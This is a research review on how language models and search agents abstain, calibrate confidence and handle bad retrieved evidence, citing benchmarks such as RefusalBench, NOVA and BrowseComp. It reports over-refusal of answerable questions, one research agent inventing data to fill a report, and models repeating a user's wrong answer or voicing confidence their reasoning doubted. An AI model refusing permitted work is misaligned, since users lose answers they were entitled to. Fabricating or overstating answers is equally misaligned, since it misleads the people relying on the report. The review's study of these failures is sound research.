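All of those models date from 2024. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested some of their successors with a better-controlled method. For the single-passage test, the researchers took 100 questions that every leading model in the study could answer, so the original question is unlikely to be the cause of a later failure. They then rewrote the question or the passage to create a specific defect, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. Some of the changes were mild enough that a competent model should still answer.

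Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with a single passage, 73.0%. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason for it, so the models declined to answer more often than these percentages indicate. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge in the single-passage test, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

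In the single-passage tests of Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. In the hand-labelled cases of Joren and colleagues, it abstained on only 4.8% of questions with sufficient text. The passages differed, and Muhamed and colleagues gave the models a set of refusal codes to choose from, which may have encouraged refusals. A model's willingness to abstain is clearly not fixed. Excessive caution also appears in other tests, such as *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in 25.9% of cases despite having enough information.

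Models also recognise bad evidence more easily when it is off topic. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 95.0% on legal questions when the passages were random. The rate fell to between 73.8% and 76.8% when three retrievers picked passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, which is the kind of bad evidence a real search engine mostly returns.

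Models have even more trouble with false passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on well-written passages with a false answer planted in them. When the models answered, they repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time, gave another wrong answer 36.2% of the time and were correct 4.3% of the time. Checking whether the context is sufficient would offer little protection, because a passage that clearly states a false answer meets the definition of sufficient context.

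### The same question with four kinds of evidence

Pagadala and colleagues used *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test that pairs difficult research questions written for the open web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have checked which documents contain the evidence for each question, and the collection includes many distracting documents on similar topics.

They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (35B), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, Google's Gemma 4 (31B) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They mainly wanted to know whether a model corrects its own earlier mistakes, so they first had each model answer all 830 questions from memory. They then kept the questions it got wrong and dropped those it got right or declined to answer. Each model's set was different, ranging from 285 questions for Qwen3.5 to 542 for Gemma, and together the sets covered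 709 different questions.

The models then answered again without search tools, with one of four kinds of evidence:

- **None.** The model got no documents.
- **Neutral.** The researchers took the best keyword matches that were not evidence documents and contained neither the correct answer nor the model's earlier wrong one.
- **Partial.** The text came from real evidence documents, but the correct answer did not appear in it.
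- **Complete.** The text came from the evidence documents and included a passage with the correct answer.

Neutral and partial texts were about as long as the complete ones, so the model could not use length to tell them apart. The researchers also varied whether, and how firmly, the conversation asserted the model's earlier wrong answer. The assistant had offered it as an unsure guess in one version and stated it as fact in another. In a third, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked for confirmation. A fourth version left it out. In total there were 26,665 test conditions.

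The table shows how often each model committed to a definite answer, right or wrong, averaged over the versions of the conversation.

| Model | None | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| gpt-oss | 68.7% | 67.0% | 77.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 83.6% | 44.1% | 63.1% | 97.9% |
| Gemma | 90.5% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 98.7% |

The models gave definite answers at nearly the same rate when the evidence was complete, but at very different rates when it was neutral. Gemma gave a definite answer less than half as often with neutral evidence as with complete evidence, while Nemotron answered almost every question with both. Most of the remaining responses were abstentions, but about 10% of Qwen3.5's responses to neutral evidence were technical failures, such as running out of space before answering.

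### Whether the evidence caused the difference

The accuracy figures make it unlikely that neutral texts often let the models infer the answer, which might have made Nemotron's willingness to answer reasonable. Such inferences were possible because the "neutral" label rests on a search for the answer's exact words, and a text can support an answer without containing them. When the earlier answer appeared as a confident statement, Nemotron's accuracy was 57.2% with complete evidence, 57.3 points higher than with neutral evidence, so its accuracy with neutral evidence was about zero. The same subtraction gives less than 1% for the other three models. In a smaller study with nine questions and five models, Pagadala and colleagues found one correct answer in 180 responses to neutral text.

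The worry is more serious for partial evidence. Based on the published accuracy figures, about 6,200 of the study's 7,092 correct responses came with complete evidence. Even if all the others came with partial evidence, at most about one in seven of those 6,408 responses was correct. Partial text did sometimes lead to the right answer, so some of the extra willingness to answer was justified, but most of the answers were wrong. Classifying evidence only as sufficient or insufficient doesn't handle such cases well. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points to a newer benchmark with five levels of evidence, including one for partial support that still lets a reader infer the answer.

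The label "complete" is also imperfect, since the answer-matching check made errors in the tests by Joren and colleagues. But Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss were each correct in more than 92% of cases when the evidence was labeled complete and the earlier answer was confident, so most of these texts must have been good enough.

The "none" column is harder to interpret because the study has no baseline for judging whether irrelevant pages make a model more or less willing to answer than no pages at all. That baseline would be a model with no documents and no earlier answer in the conversation, but the researchers used that condition to select the questions. Every model had given a definite wrong answer to every question in its set, so the commitment rate there is 100% by design. The researchers didn't run the condition again, and a second attempt would probably have produced some abstentions by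 chance. Gemma abstained on 383 questions, about 71% of its set, when it saw neutral text and no earlier answer, but an unknown share of those abstentions would have happened without the text.

A fairer comparison keeps the wording of the earlier answer the same and changes only the documents. Pagadala and colleagues report how often each model repeated its earlier answer, both as a share of all responses and as a share of definite answers. Dividing the first share by the second gives the commitment rate for each wording. The table shows the approximate rates, first with no documents and then with neutral ones.

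| Model | Assistant had guessed | Assistant had been confident | User insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 94% → 97% | 99% → 99% | 98% → 99% |
| gpt-oss | 79% → 78% | 81% → 82% | 46% → 32% |
| Qwen3.5 | 74% → 45% | 98% → 58% | 79% → 30% |
| Gemma | 89% → 48% | 98% → 61% | 84% → 30% |

Under every wording, Qwen3.5 and Gemma were much less likely to answer when given documents that didn't answer the question than when given no documents. This is the opposite of what Joren and colleagues saw in 2024, when retrieved text made models abstain less. Nemotron showed no such drop. For gpt-oss, neutral documents made almost no difference unless the user insisted. That response is defensible, since a page without the answer adds little useful information.

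Part of the contrast with 2024 may come from the instructions. Pagadala and colleagues told the models to use the information in the conversation and to state when they could not determine an answer. A chatbot without such an instruction might abstain less. Pagadala and colleagues sampled only one response per condition and labeled the results with language models and fixed rules, without an independent human check. Small differences in these tables may be noise, but noise can't explain the gap between Gemma and Nemotron.

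### How an earlier wrong answer changes abstention

The wording of the earlier answer strongly affected abstention. With neutral text, a confident earlier answer lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points compared with no earlier answer. Of the 383 questions on which Gemma had abstained, it still abstained on 190, but on 160 it gave the wrong answer from the conversation. The documents were identical and did not support that answer. A model that abstains when the evidence is poor can apparently still be led to answer by its own earlier claim.

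An insistent user had a different effect. With neutral text, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, but barely changed for Gemma and stayed near zero for Nemotron. The user had also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the scoring rule can count "I can't confirm that" as an abstention, so the increases may not mean that pressure made these models more careful. The experiment changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once, so it can't show which was responsible.

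Insistence also made gpt-oss abstain more often when it had the complete text. Its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. Nemotron instead repeated the user's wrong answer 49.1% of the time when the user insisted. Its accuracy was 73.2% with no earlier answer, 57.2% after a confident one, and 40.3% after insistence.

In the small study, the researchers also tried telling models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Nemotron's abstentions rose from 2 to 13 in 72 responses, while its wrong answers fell from 39 to 25 and its correct answers from 31 to 29. The other five responses under this instruction had no readable answer. Qwen3.5, which already abstained often, hardly changed.

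### The same evidence inside a search

Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search the document collection themselves. Each search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview, and the model could open any of them. It had up to 20 rounds before it had to answer.

Better search results did not reliably lead to better answers. In one comparison on 100 questions, searches that returned 20 results instead of five found a larger share of the documents containing the answer, an increase of 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about five points.

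In another experiment, on about 25 questions per model, the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first list of results. Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 38% of these runs without the earlier wrong answer and 46% with it. Qwen3.5 did so in 40% and 36%. A model can't judge whether the page is sufficient without opening it, so a confident answer at that point reflects the model's choice of what to read as much as a misjudgement of the evidence.

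The researchers then bypassed the choice by putting the decisive passage in the model's input at the start. Compared with a neutral passage, this raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less mainly because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached the limit and then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct.

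Counting every missing answer as an abstention would make Nemotron look like one of the more careful models. Across all versions of this experiment, it ended 118 of 203 runs without an answer the scoring program could read. Of these, 92 were blank and 23 had an answer in bold type, which the program did not accept. When given neutral text directly, the same model had abstained in less than 1% of cases.

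## Analyses of whether confidence falls when the evidence is bad

A model that answers from poor evidence can still give its answer low confidence, which can serve as a warning to users. Experiments that record only whether a model answered don't measure this confidence. Researchers have measured it using stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers, and some have also examined the models' internals.

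### Stated confidence

*NOVA* tested four open models from 2024 or early 2025, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, and two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The researchers asked each model 2,550 questions from four benchmarks. With each question, they provided three Wikipedia passages found by a keyword or an embedding retriever, and they asked for an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%.

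Average calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.58 for every pairing of model and retriever. The paper cites earlier work that treats 0.25 as unsatisfactory. AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68, so confidence was only a little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Among the benchmarks, calibration error was lowest, at 0.17 to 0.27, on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions are easier to guess.

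Hard questions alone could produce numbers like these, so the researchers also controlled which passages each model received. In the baseline, the model received only a "gold" passage, which supports the correct answer. In the other runs, it also received two passages of one kind that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Irrelevant passages were unrelated to the question, related ones were on topic but lacked the answer, and counterfactual ones supported a wrong answer. The table gives the average calibration error over the four benchmarks, and the ranges cover different positions of the gold passage.

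| Passages in the input | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| Gold and two related | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

Both models were fairly well calibrated with the gold passage alone, but very badly calibrated when other passages contradicted it. On the two benchmarks for which the paper plots confidence, the models were about as confident with contradictory passages as with the gold passage alone. Most of the extra calibration error must therefore come from accuracy falling while confidence barely changed. When the gold passage came first, Llama's AUROC dropped to 0.431, meaning its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

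One test question is about the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. The gold passage gives Rigel VII, and the two counterfactual passages give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama answered Omicron Persei 8, with the explanation that the passages conflicted and this one seemed the most direct statement. It still reported 80% confidence, although someone with only these three passages and no reason to trust one over another would be right about a third of the time.

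Adding irrelevant or related passages to the gold one had a smaller effect, but oddly it raised confidence. High confidence may be justified in these runs, because the answer is still in the input, but two passages that don't bear on the question are no reason to be more certain of it. The researchers suggest that the amount of text alone makes models falsely certain. Joren and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why retrieved text made models abstain less.

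A failed search usually returns no gold passage, a case *NOVA* reports only for Llama. Calibration error was 0.273 with irrelevant passages and 0.258 with related ones, nearly three times the error with the gold passage alone. But AUROC was 0.738 and 0.690, respectively, slightly higher than the 0.684 with the gold passage. Llama's confidence was far from its accuracy, but it still distinguished correct from incorrect answers fairly well.

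With only counterfactual passages, the error reached 0.777. A model would produce an error of that size if it repeated the false answers with about 80% confidence and was almost never right. This result is less clearly a fault than the one with mixed passages, because when every passage gives the same false answer, the model could detect the mistake only from memory.

### Whether memory should settle a conflict

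*NOVA* proposes three rules for how a model should respond to retrieved passages. If the passages contradict each other, the model should give the same answer and confidence as it would without them. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should answer from memory.

The rule on irrelevant passages is hard to dispute, but the rule on contradictions can discard useful evidence. The researchers justify it by saying that a model can't reliably tell which source is correct. Suppose a town elected a new mayor last month, and a search returns an old page that names the former mayor and a new page that names the successor. A model that learned about the town before the election would remember the former mayor. Under the rule, it would give that name with whatever confidence it had before it searched, which could be very high, even though the dates on the two pages show which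 name is current.

*NOVA*'s tests don't reveal this problem, because Gemini invented the passages that contradicted the benchmark. They were false by design, never newer sources correcting older ones. In their discussion, the researchers describe the rule more modestly, as a way to avoid overconfidence when passages disagree, even if the answer stays wrong. A model could do that by lowering its confidence and reporting both versions, without discarding the newer page.

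### Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples

The researchers then trained the models to follow these rules, using supervised fine-tuning rather than the reinforcement learning that other researchers have used for stated confidence. To produce the training examples, each model wrote 16 responses to each training question, 96,000 in all. In each response, it judged the passages before giving an answer and a confidence. A program discarded responses that misjudged a passage or didn't apply the rules. For each remaining question, it kept the response whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or to 0% for a wrong one. After the researchers balanced the types of evidence, 1,945 examples remained for each model.

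The table shows average calibration error. The first three columns of figures use the controlled passages. The last uses passages from a real embedding retriever and compares the models before and after training.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with rules in the prompt | Trained | Real retriever, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.472 → 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.517 → 0.306 |
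| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama) | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.429 → 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen) | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.548 → 0.415 |

Training helped every model, and the benefit carried over from invented passages to retrieved ones. On the controlled passages, putting the rules in the prompt instead produced between a third and two thirds of the improvement that training did, so the untrained models could already do part of the task when told to. Training on only the answers and confidence figures, without the written judgements of the passages, worsened both DeepSeek models' calibration.

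*NOVA* has some evidence that its trained models did not reduce their calibration error just by lowering their confidence on everything. The researchers took the untrained models' responses and replaced only those for one type of evidence with rule-following ones. For Llama, this reduced calibration error by 0.075 for questions with conflicting passages, 0.064 for questions with no useful passage, and 0.034 for questions with one useful passage. Qwen2.5 also improved least on questions with one useful passage. Both models therefore improved more where the evidence was worse, although the groups may have differed in size.

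Even after training, three of the four models had errors above 0.25 with the real embedding retriever. Llama's accuracy fell by about 5%, while the other three models gained 1 to 2 points. The researchers didn't test larger or proprietary models, so it is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 also stay confident when their passages conflict.

### Token probabilities

The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens cost nothing extra to compute, and developers who run an open model can read them directly. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, combine them into one score by taking their geometric mean:

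confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens.

The score measures how predictable the answer's wording was to the model, which is a poor guide to the quality of the search. When a model copies a birthplace from a passage, every token may be highly predictable even if the passage is about a different Shannon. *NOVA* adds that token probabilities reflect both the passages and the model's memory, so a developer can't tell from the score which one produced the certainty.

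In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou altered facts in documents and gave the documents to models of the time. A model was more likely to adopt the document's version if it had assigned a low probability to its own initial answer. Token probabilities thus helped predict whether a model would answer from memory or from the document, but the answer it gave could still be wrong.

Lee and colleagues calculated confidence on answers that the models wrote without retrieved text, so the score would be the same whether the search found the right page or nothing. Their study therefore tests whether a system can tell when to trust memory over retrieval, but not whether confidence falls after a bad search.

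The score did poorly even at that. Lee and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, some fine-tuned on the documents in question. AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 and calibration error from 0.49 to 0.72. On 2,860 questions about scientific and encyclopaedic documents, Llama's average confidence was 0.65 and its accuracy was 7%. Its accuracy was only 24% on the tenth of questions where it was most confident. Lee and colleagues note that the score does not estimate the probability of being right, so AUROC is a fairer measure than calibration error. One set of Llama's answers came from a faulty prompt template, and correcting the template lowered its AUROC to 0.60.

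A better score would hardly have helped in this setting. Answers from retrieval alone were correct on 73% to 85% of the questions, and each model's memory was right where retrieval was wrong on only 5 to 14 of the 2,860. This is partly because a model wrote the questions from the passages that contain the answers. But memory did no better when retrieval was poor. Llama's memory was right on only 4% to 8% of the questions for which the retriever did not rank the right passage first, or did not place it in the top four. This is a problem for *NOVA*'s advice to answer from memory when no passage helps, because with specialised documents like these, a well-calibrated confidence in such an answer would be below 10%.

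*NOVA* reports one measure based on token probabilities for answers written with retrieved passages. The model judges whether its own answer is true, and its confidence is the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False". On the controlled passages, this measure had an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.59, while asking the same models for a percentage gave 0.61 to 0.73. These figures pool good and bad evidence, so they don't show how much the probability of "True" changes when the passages get worse. Still, a developer has little reason to choose this measure over asking for a percentage based on these results.

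### Why agreement can hide a bad search

Developers who can't see token probabilities often sample several answers to the same question and treat agreement as confidence. If all five answers are "Petoskey", the system treats that answer as reliable. A short derivation shows why this method can fail when the answers depend on a search.

Let q be the question, c the context (the set of passages that the search puts in the model's input) and r a response. The probability of a response is then a sum over all the contexts the search might return:

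p(r | q) = Σ p(r | q, c) p(c | q)

Each term multiplies the chance that the search returns a context by the chance that the model gives response r after reading it. Now suppose one context, c*, turns up with probability α. The sum splits in two:

p(r | q) = α p(r | q, c*) + (1 − α) p(r | q, some other context)

If α is 0.95, all the other contexts together can shift the probability of any response by at most 5 percentage points. If the system searches once and samples five answers from the same passages, α is 1 and the last term is zero. The samples then measure only how consistently the model answers from that one context.

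Suppose a search for Claude Shannon's birthplace returns the article about his childhood in Gaylord 95% of the time, and the model answers "Gaylord" in 98% of the cases where it reads that article. Even if every other context led it to "Petoskey", it would answer "Gaylord" 93% of the time, and five sampled answers would all be "Gaylord" about 70% of the time. Now suppose the search instead returns a reliable biography 95% of the time, and the model answers "Petoskey" in 98% of the cases where it reads that biography. The five answers would agree just as often, but this time they would be right, so you can't tell the two situations apart from the answers alone.

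Checking whether sampled answers agree detects some bad searches. If the passages don't contain the answer and the model guesses differently each time, the samples will disagree. The check fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

### The Osireion case and silent errors

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a failure called *retrieval-state lock-in*, in which repeated samples rely on the same empty or wrong search result, so sampling again can't expose the error.

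His main example is a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument at Abydos. The correct answer is Seti I. The retriever selected Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and the model gave that answer in all five samples.

Julka's system retrieves from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations such as "born in", which makes it possible to inspect what the search found. He scores three things separately, with a higher score always meaning more risk. One score measures how much the sampled answers differ. Another measures whether the answer is reachable in the graph from the entities in the question. The third compares the answer with the retrieved passages:

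evidence risk = (1 − (supporting passages − contradicting passages) / all passages) / 2

In the Osireion case, the model gave the same wrong answer five times, so disagreement among the answers was close to zero. The graph score was 0.44, on the safe side of Julka's threshold of 0.5, because the graph connected Ramesses II to the question. But every retrieved passage the model had been given contradicted the answer, so the evidence risk was (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, the highest possible value.

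To find out how common such errors are, Julka ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on six sets of questions. He sampled five answers to each question and counted the errors on which all five agreed. These made up 42% of the 339 errors with the graph retriever and 59% of the 280 errors with an ordinary embedding retriever. The share for the graph retriever ranged from 8% on a set of clinical questions to 67% on a biomedical set with yes, no or maybe answers, where agreement comes easily. Taking more samples helped only a little. On one set, the share for the embedding retriever fell from 79% with five samples to 68% with 20.

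Julka treats these shares as upper limits on lock-in. A model can also repeat a false belief despite having good passages, and some of the benchmark questions are ambiguous.

He then switched off the system's backup searches, so that it often retrieved nothing. On the clinical questions, 48 of the 66 wrong answers were silent. In all 48, the search had returned nothing and GPT-4o-mini had given the same answer from memory every time. Agreement now tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones (AUROC 0.233). The model's stated confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones here (AUROC 0.89), but it was close to chance on a set of questions that required combining several facts. A developer can detect an empty search without either signal, by checking whether the search returned anything.

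### Requiring three checks to pass

Julka's decision rule accepts an answer only if it passes three checks. Disagreement among the samples must be in the lower half for that set of questions, and the evidence and graph scores must each be no higher than 0.5. Of 1,117 answers, 86 (7.7%) passed, and 91.9% of those were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers.

More than half of the accepted answers came from the clinical set, on which Julka had tuned the graph score. An automatic judge rated all 48 of them correct, but 95% of all answers in that set were correct. On the other five sets, 31 of 38 accepted answers were correct, or 82%, compared with about 63% of all answers. Over all six sets, 92% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 81.4% when agreement alone was used with a threshold strict enough to accept the same share of answers. The extra checks therefore help, but the rule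 still rejects nine in ten correct answers. Julka intends rejected answers to go to human review or ordinary handling, which is realistic in a hospital but less so in a search product that people use all day.

The evidence check is also limited, because it catches contradiction but not a lack of support. Passages that neither support nor contradict an answer give a score of exactly 0.5, which passes, and 74% of the clinical answers got this score. For example, an article about Shannon's childhood that never mentions his birthplace would pass as evidence for an answer about where he was born.

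Some errors pass every check. In a case about the Baltic Cup, a football tournament, the graph connected the wrong answer to the question, the passages supported it, and the samples agreed. Catching this error would require noticing that the passages were about the wrong thing.

### Disturbing the search

In 2025, Heydar Soudani and co-authors published an axiomatic analysis of how an uncertainty score should respond when a document is added to the model's input. For example, uncertainty should fall if the document supports the answer and rise if the document contradicts it. According to Julka, the analysis showed that standard scores can't reliably assess correctness in RAG. In *NOVA*, stated confidence stayed level when passages contradicted the gold passage, so it didn't meet the requirement about contradiction.

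Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, try to repair agreement itself. Their method, R2C, is for systems that search several times while reasoning about a question. The system first answers normally. R2C then runs it again several times, and in each run changes one randomly chosen step in one of three ways:

- It rewords the search query, which may bring back different documents.
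- It tells the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful or misleading, and to search again on that basis.
- It has the model check its final answer against what the question asked for.

After the change, the system continues as usual, so a new query can lead to new documents, which lead to further queries. Confidence is the share of these runs that end in the original answer, so six runs out of ten gives a confidence of 0.6.

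In the equation above, R2C makes a single context less likely to dominate. A model that answers "Gaylord" from the childhood article might repeat that answer however many times it is sampled, but change it when a reworded search finds a biography. Across five systems and three datasets, R2C's average AUROC was 82%, more than 5% better than the strongest earlier methods. It retrieved an average of 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for other methods. It also reached a similar quality with about three runs, compared with ten for the others.

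Soudani and colleagues used the R2C score to decide when a system should answer "I don't know", and two measures of abstention improved by about 5%. But R2C can't help when every page the system can retrieve repeats the same error, since all the changed searches would lead to the same answer.

### Signals inside the model

These signals all come from what a model writes or the probabilities it gives to its words. To find out whether a model registers weak evidence even when these signals don't show it, researchers examine *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads and writes.

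*ReDeEP* (2024) traced unsupported claims in RAG answers to two parts of the network. *Copying heads* carry information from the retrieved text into the answer, and certain feed-forward layers add knowledge stored during training. Claims tended to be unsupported when the copying heads used too little of the text and the feed-forward layers relied too much on memory. ReDeEP turns this into a score for each token, which it averages over the answer:

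hallucination score = α × (use of memory) − β × (use of retrieved text)

Here α and β are positive weights fitted to data, and the two quantities are sums over the relevant layers and heads. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), the method can also strengthen the copying heads and weaken the feed-forward layers as the model writes.

The score shows where an answer came from, not whether the search went well. If a model takes "Gaylord" from the childhood article, its score should be low because it is relying heavily on the retrieved text. If it recalls "Petoskey" after a useless search, its score should be high, even though the answer is right. Strengthening the copying heads could do harm when the retrieved page is wrong. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) cites earlier probing work which found that models strongly tend to use only the context when it contains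 a relevant document. It also observes that most studies have used hidden states to detect hallucinations or conflicts without first examining how different kinds of retrieved text affect those states.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tests more directly whether a model internally represents the quality of its evidence. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the hidden states of one layer before the model starts to answer. In 16 models of different designs and sizes, the probe could distinguish sufficient, insufficient and contradictory evidence, with an accuracy of up to 0.91. Smaller models still tended to answer every question, and larger ones tended to refuse too often. None handled contradictory documents well. They gave confident answers even though the probe could detect the contradiction beforehand.

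This is the best evidence so far that some of the failure happens after a model has read the retrieved text. The network contains information about the contradiction, but the answer doesn't reflect it. Using the probe to decide when to answer cut false answers by up to 75% compared with the best prompting method. That figure and the 0.91 are best cases, so typical results may be lower.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. A probe learns from labelled examples and may pick up on something superficial, such as the presence of two rival names in the text. In the paper, researchers partly addressed this problem by replacing hidden states at the relevant layers. The models' behaviour changed reliably, so those layers do influence whether and how a model answers. But an artificial change can affect a model's behaviour in ways that its ordinary processing does not.

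For now, probes are mainly useful to the companies that run the models. A developer using a hosted model usually sees only its text and perhaps some token probabilities, so the provider would have to run the probe and share the result.

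## Experiments with models that run their own searches

Unlike a model given fixed passages, a search agent can respond to weak results by rewording the query and searching again. It can also stop and report that it found nothing, or answer anyway. If it searches again, its answer may not show that it reacted sensibly to the bad search.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) classified the errors in agents' search records and found that GPT-5-mini's errors came mostly from stopping too early or only skimming its results. The research system Step Deep Research tended instead to invent data when evidence was missing, apparently to fill out the required structure of its report.

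### Search and unanswerable questions

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by researchers at Apple and Duke University, tests whether access to search makes models less willing to abstain. The researchers collected 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable, and matched these with answerable questions of similar meaning and length. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered with and without a search tool, which covered Wikipedia and allowed up to 10 searches per question.

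For most of the nine models, search greatly improved accuracy on the answerable questions and slightly reduced correct abstention on the unanswerable ones. Average accuracy rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. The paper reports that the average rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, although its results for the individual models average 53.6% without search. Hermes3-3B, a small model, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average. Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search. With about 600 unanswerable questions, a change of two or three points for a single model could be chance.

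When the researchers also raised the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. The average of its answer accuracy and abstention rate rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with up to three, then levelled off, so the later searches used more resources without helping. Models may not use all the searches they are allowed. On the questions they handled correctly, six models averaged only 0.62 searches, so many of the answers "with search" involved no search. The researchers cut these runs short at different points and found that an average of 0.36 searches would have been enough.

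The researchers used questions that no retriever could answer, such as how many eggs tigers lay, to separate the model's decision from the quality of retrieval. These questions therefore don't test how models respond when a search fails to find an answer that exists. The researchers came closer to testing that when they gave six models the same questions with different document collections. When they replaced current Wikipedia with a noisy web collection that excluded Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.1%, and abstention on the unanswerable questions stayed at about 50%. But a combined measure of tokens and search calls per correct response was 3.6 times as high. The researchers take this as a sign that models search more when results are poor. That would be a reasonable response, though longer documents would also raise the measure. Live web search gave the highest accuracy, 72.3%,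 and the lowest abstention rate, 46.5%.

### Pages that give a reason to abstain

The strongest sign that these models respond to what they find is that their abstention rate varies with the content of the retrieved documents. A language model sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for example by stating that something is unknown. The six models abstained on 16% to 20% of questions when a search returned only supporting documents, and on 89% to 99% when it returned only documents indicating there was no answer.

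This comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions. Famous unsolved problems tend to have pages that call them unsolved, but a model may also recognise such problems without reading those pages. The researchers then added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each indicating that the question had no answer. The average abstention rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the retriever ranked these documents too low, or that ordinary pages outnumbered them, so the experiment doesn't show how models would respond if they reliably read such a document.

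Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer, because people mostly write about what they know. A failed search can likewise return text that doesn't indicate the answer is missing. Nothing in the article about Claude Shannon's childhood in Gaylord indicates that it omits his birthplace, so the model has to detect this itself.

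Instructions had a larger effect than the added documents. Telling the models that abstention was a valid response raised the average abstention rate to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. GPT-4o-mini abstained less on an unanswerable question when all the previous questions in the conversation had been answerable.

### Reasoning models and abstention

Many search agents are reasoning models, which write out long working notes before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain from answering, though the models they tested had no search tools. On their benchmark of 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were trained from. Letting the models reason for longer generally improved accuracy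 but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

The models often expressed doubt in their working notes but not in their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is responsible, because it favours definite answers to questions with a clear solution. In support of this, they found that the training stage with this kind of reward reduced abstention in another family of models. Developers often train search agents on a similar reward, according to *Over-Searching*, so the same problem could arise when a search fails.

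The effect was much smaller in the experiments with search. With search, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B abstained on 52.5% of the unanswerable questions and the reasoning version on 51.2%. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%. Both differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models, all from 2024 or early 2025, and applying it to search agents in general would be unwise.

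### Confidence with and without search

Abstention rates don't show how sure a model was when it did answer. In OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025), models answer 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online and give a confidence figure with each answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that both BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), found higher calibration error in agents with tools than in models on their own. *BrowseComp-ZH* reports calibration errors of 39% to 65% for five AI search products, which answered only 8% to 26% of the questions correctly. With accuracy this low, calibration error mostly reflects how confident the product is.

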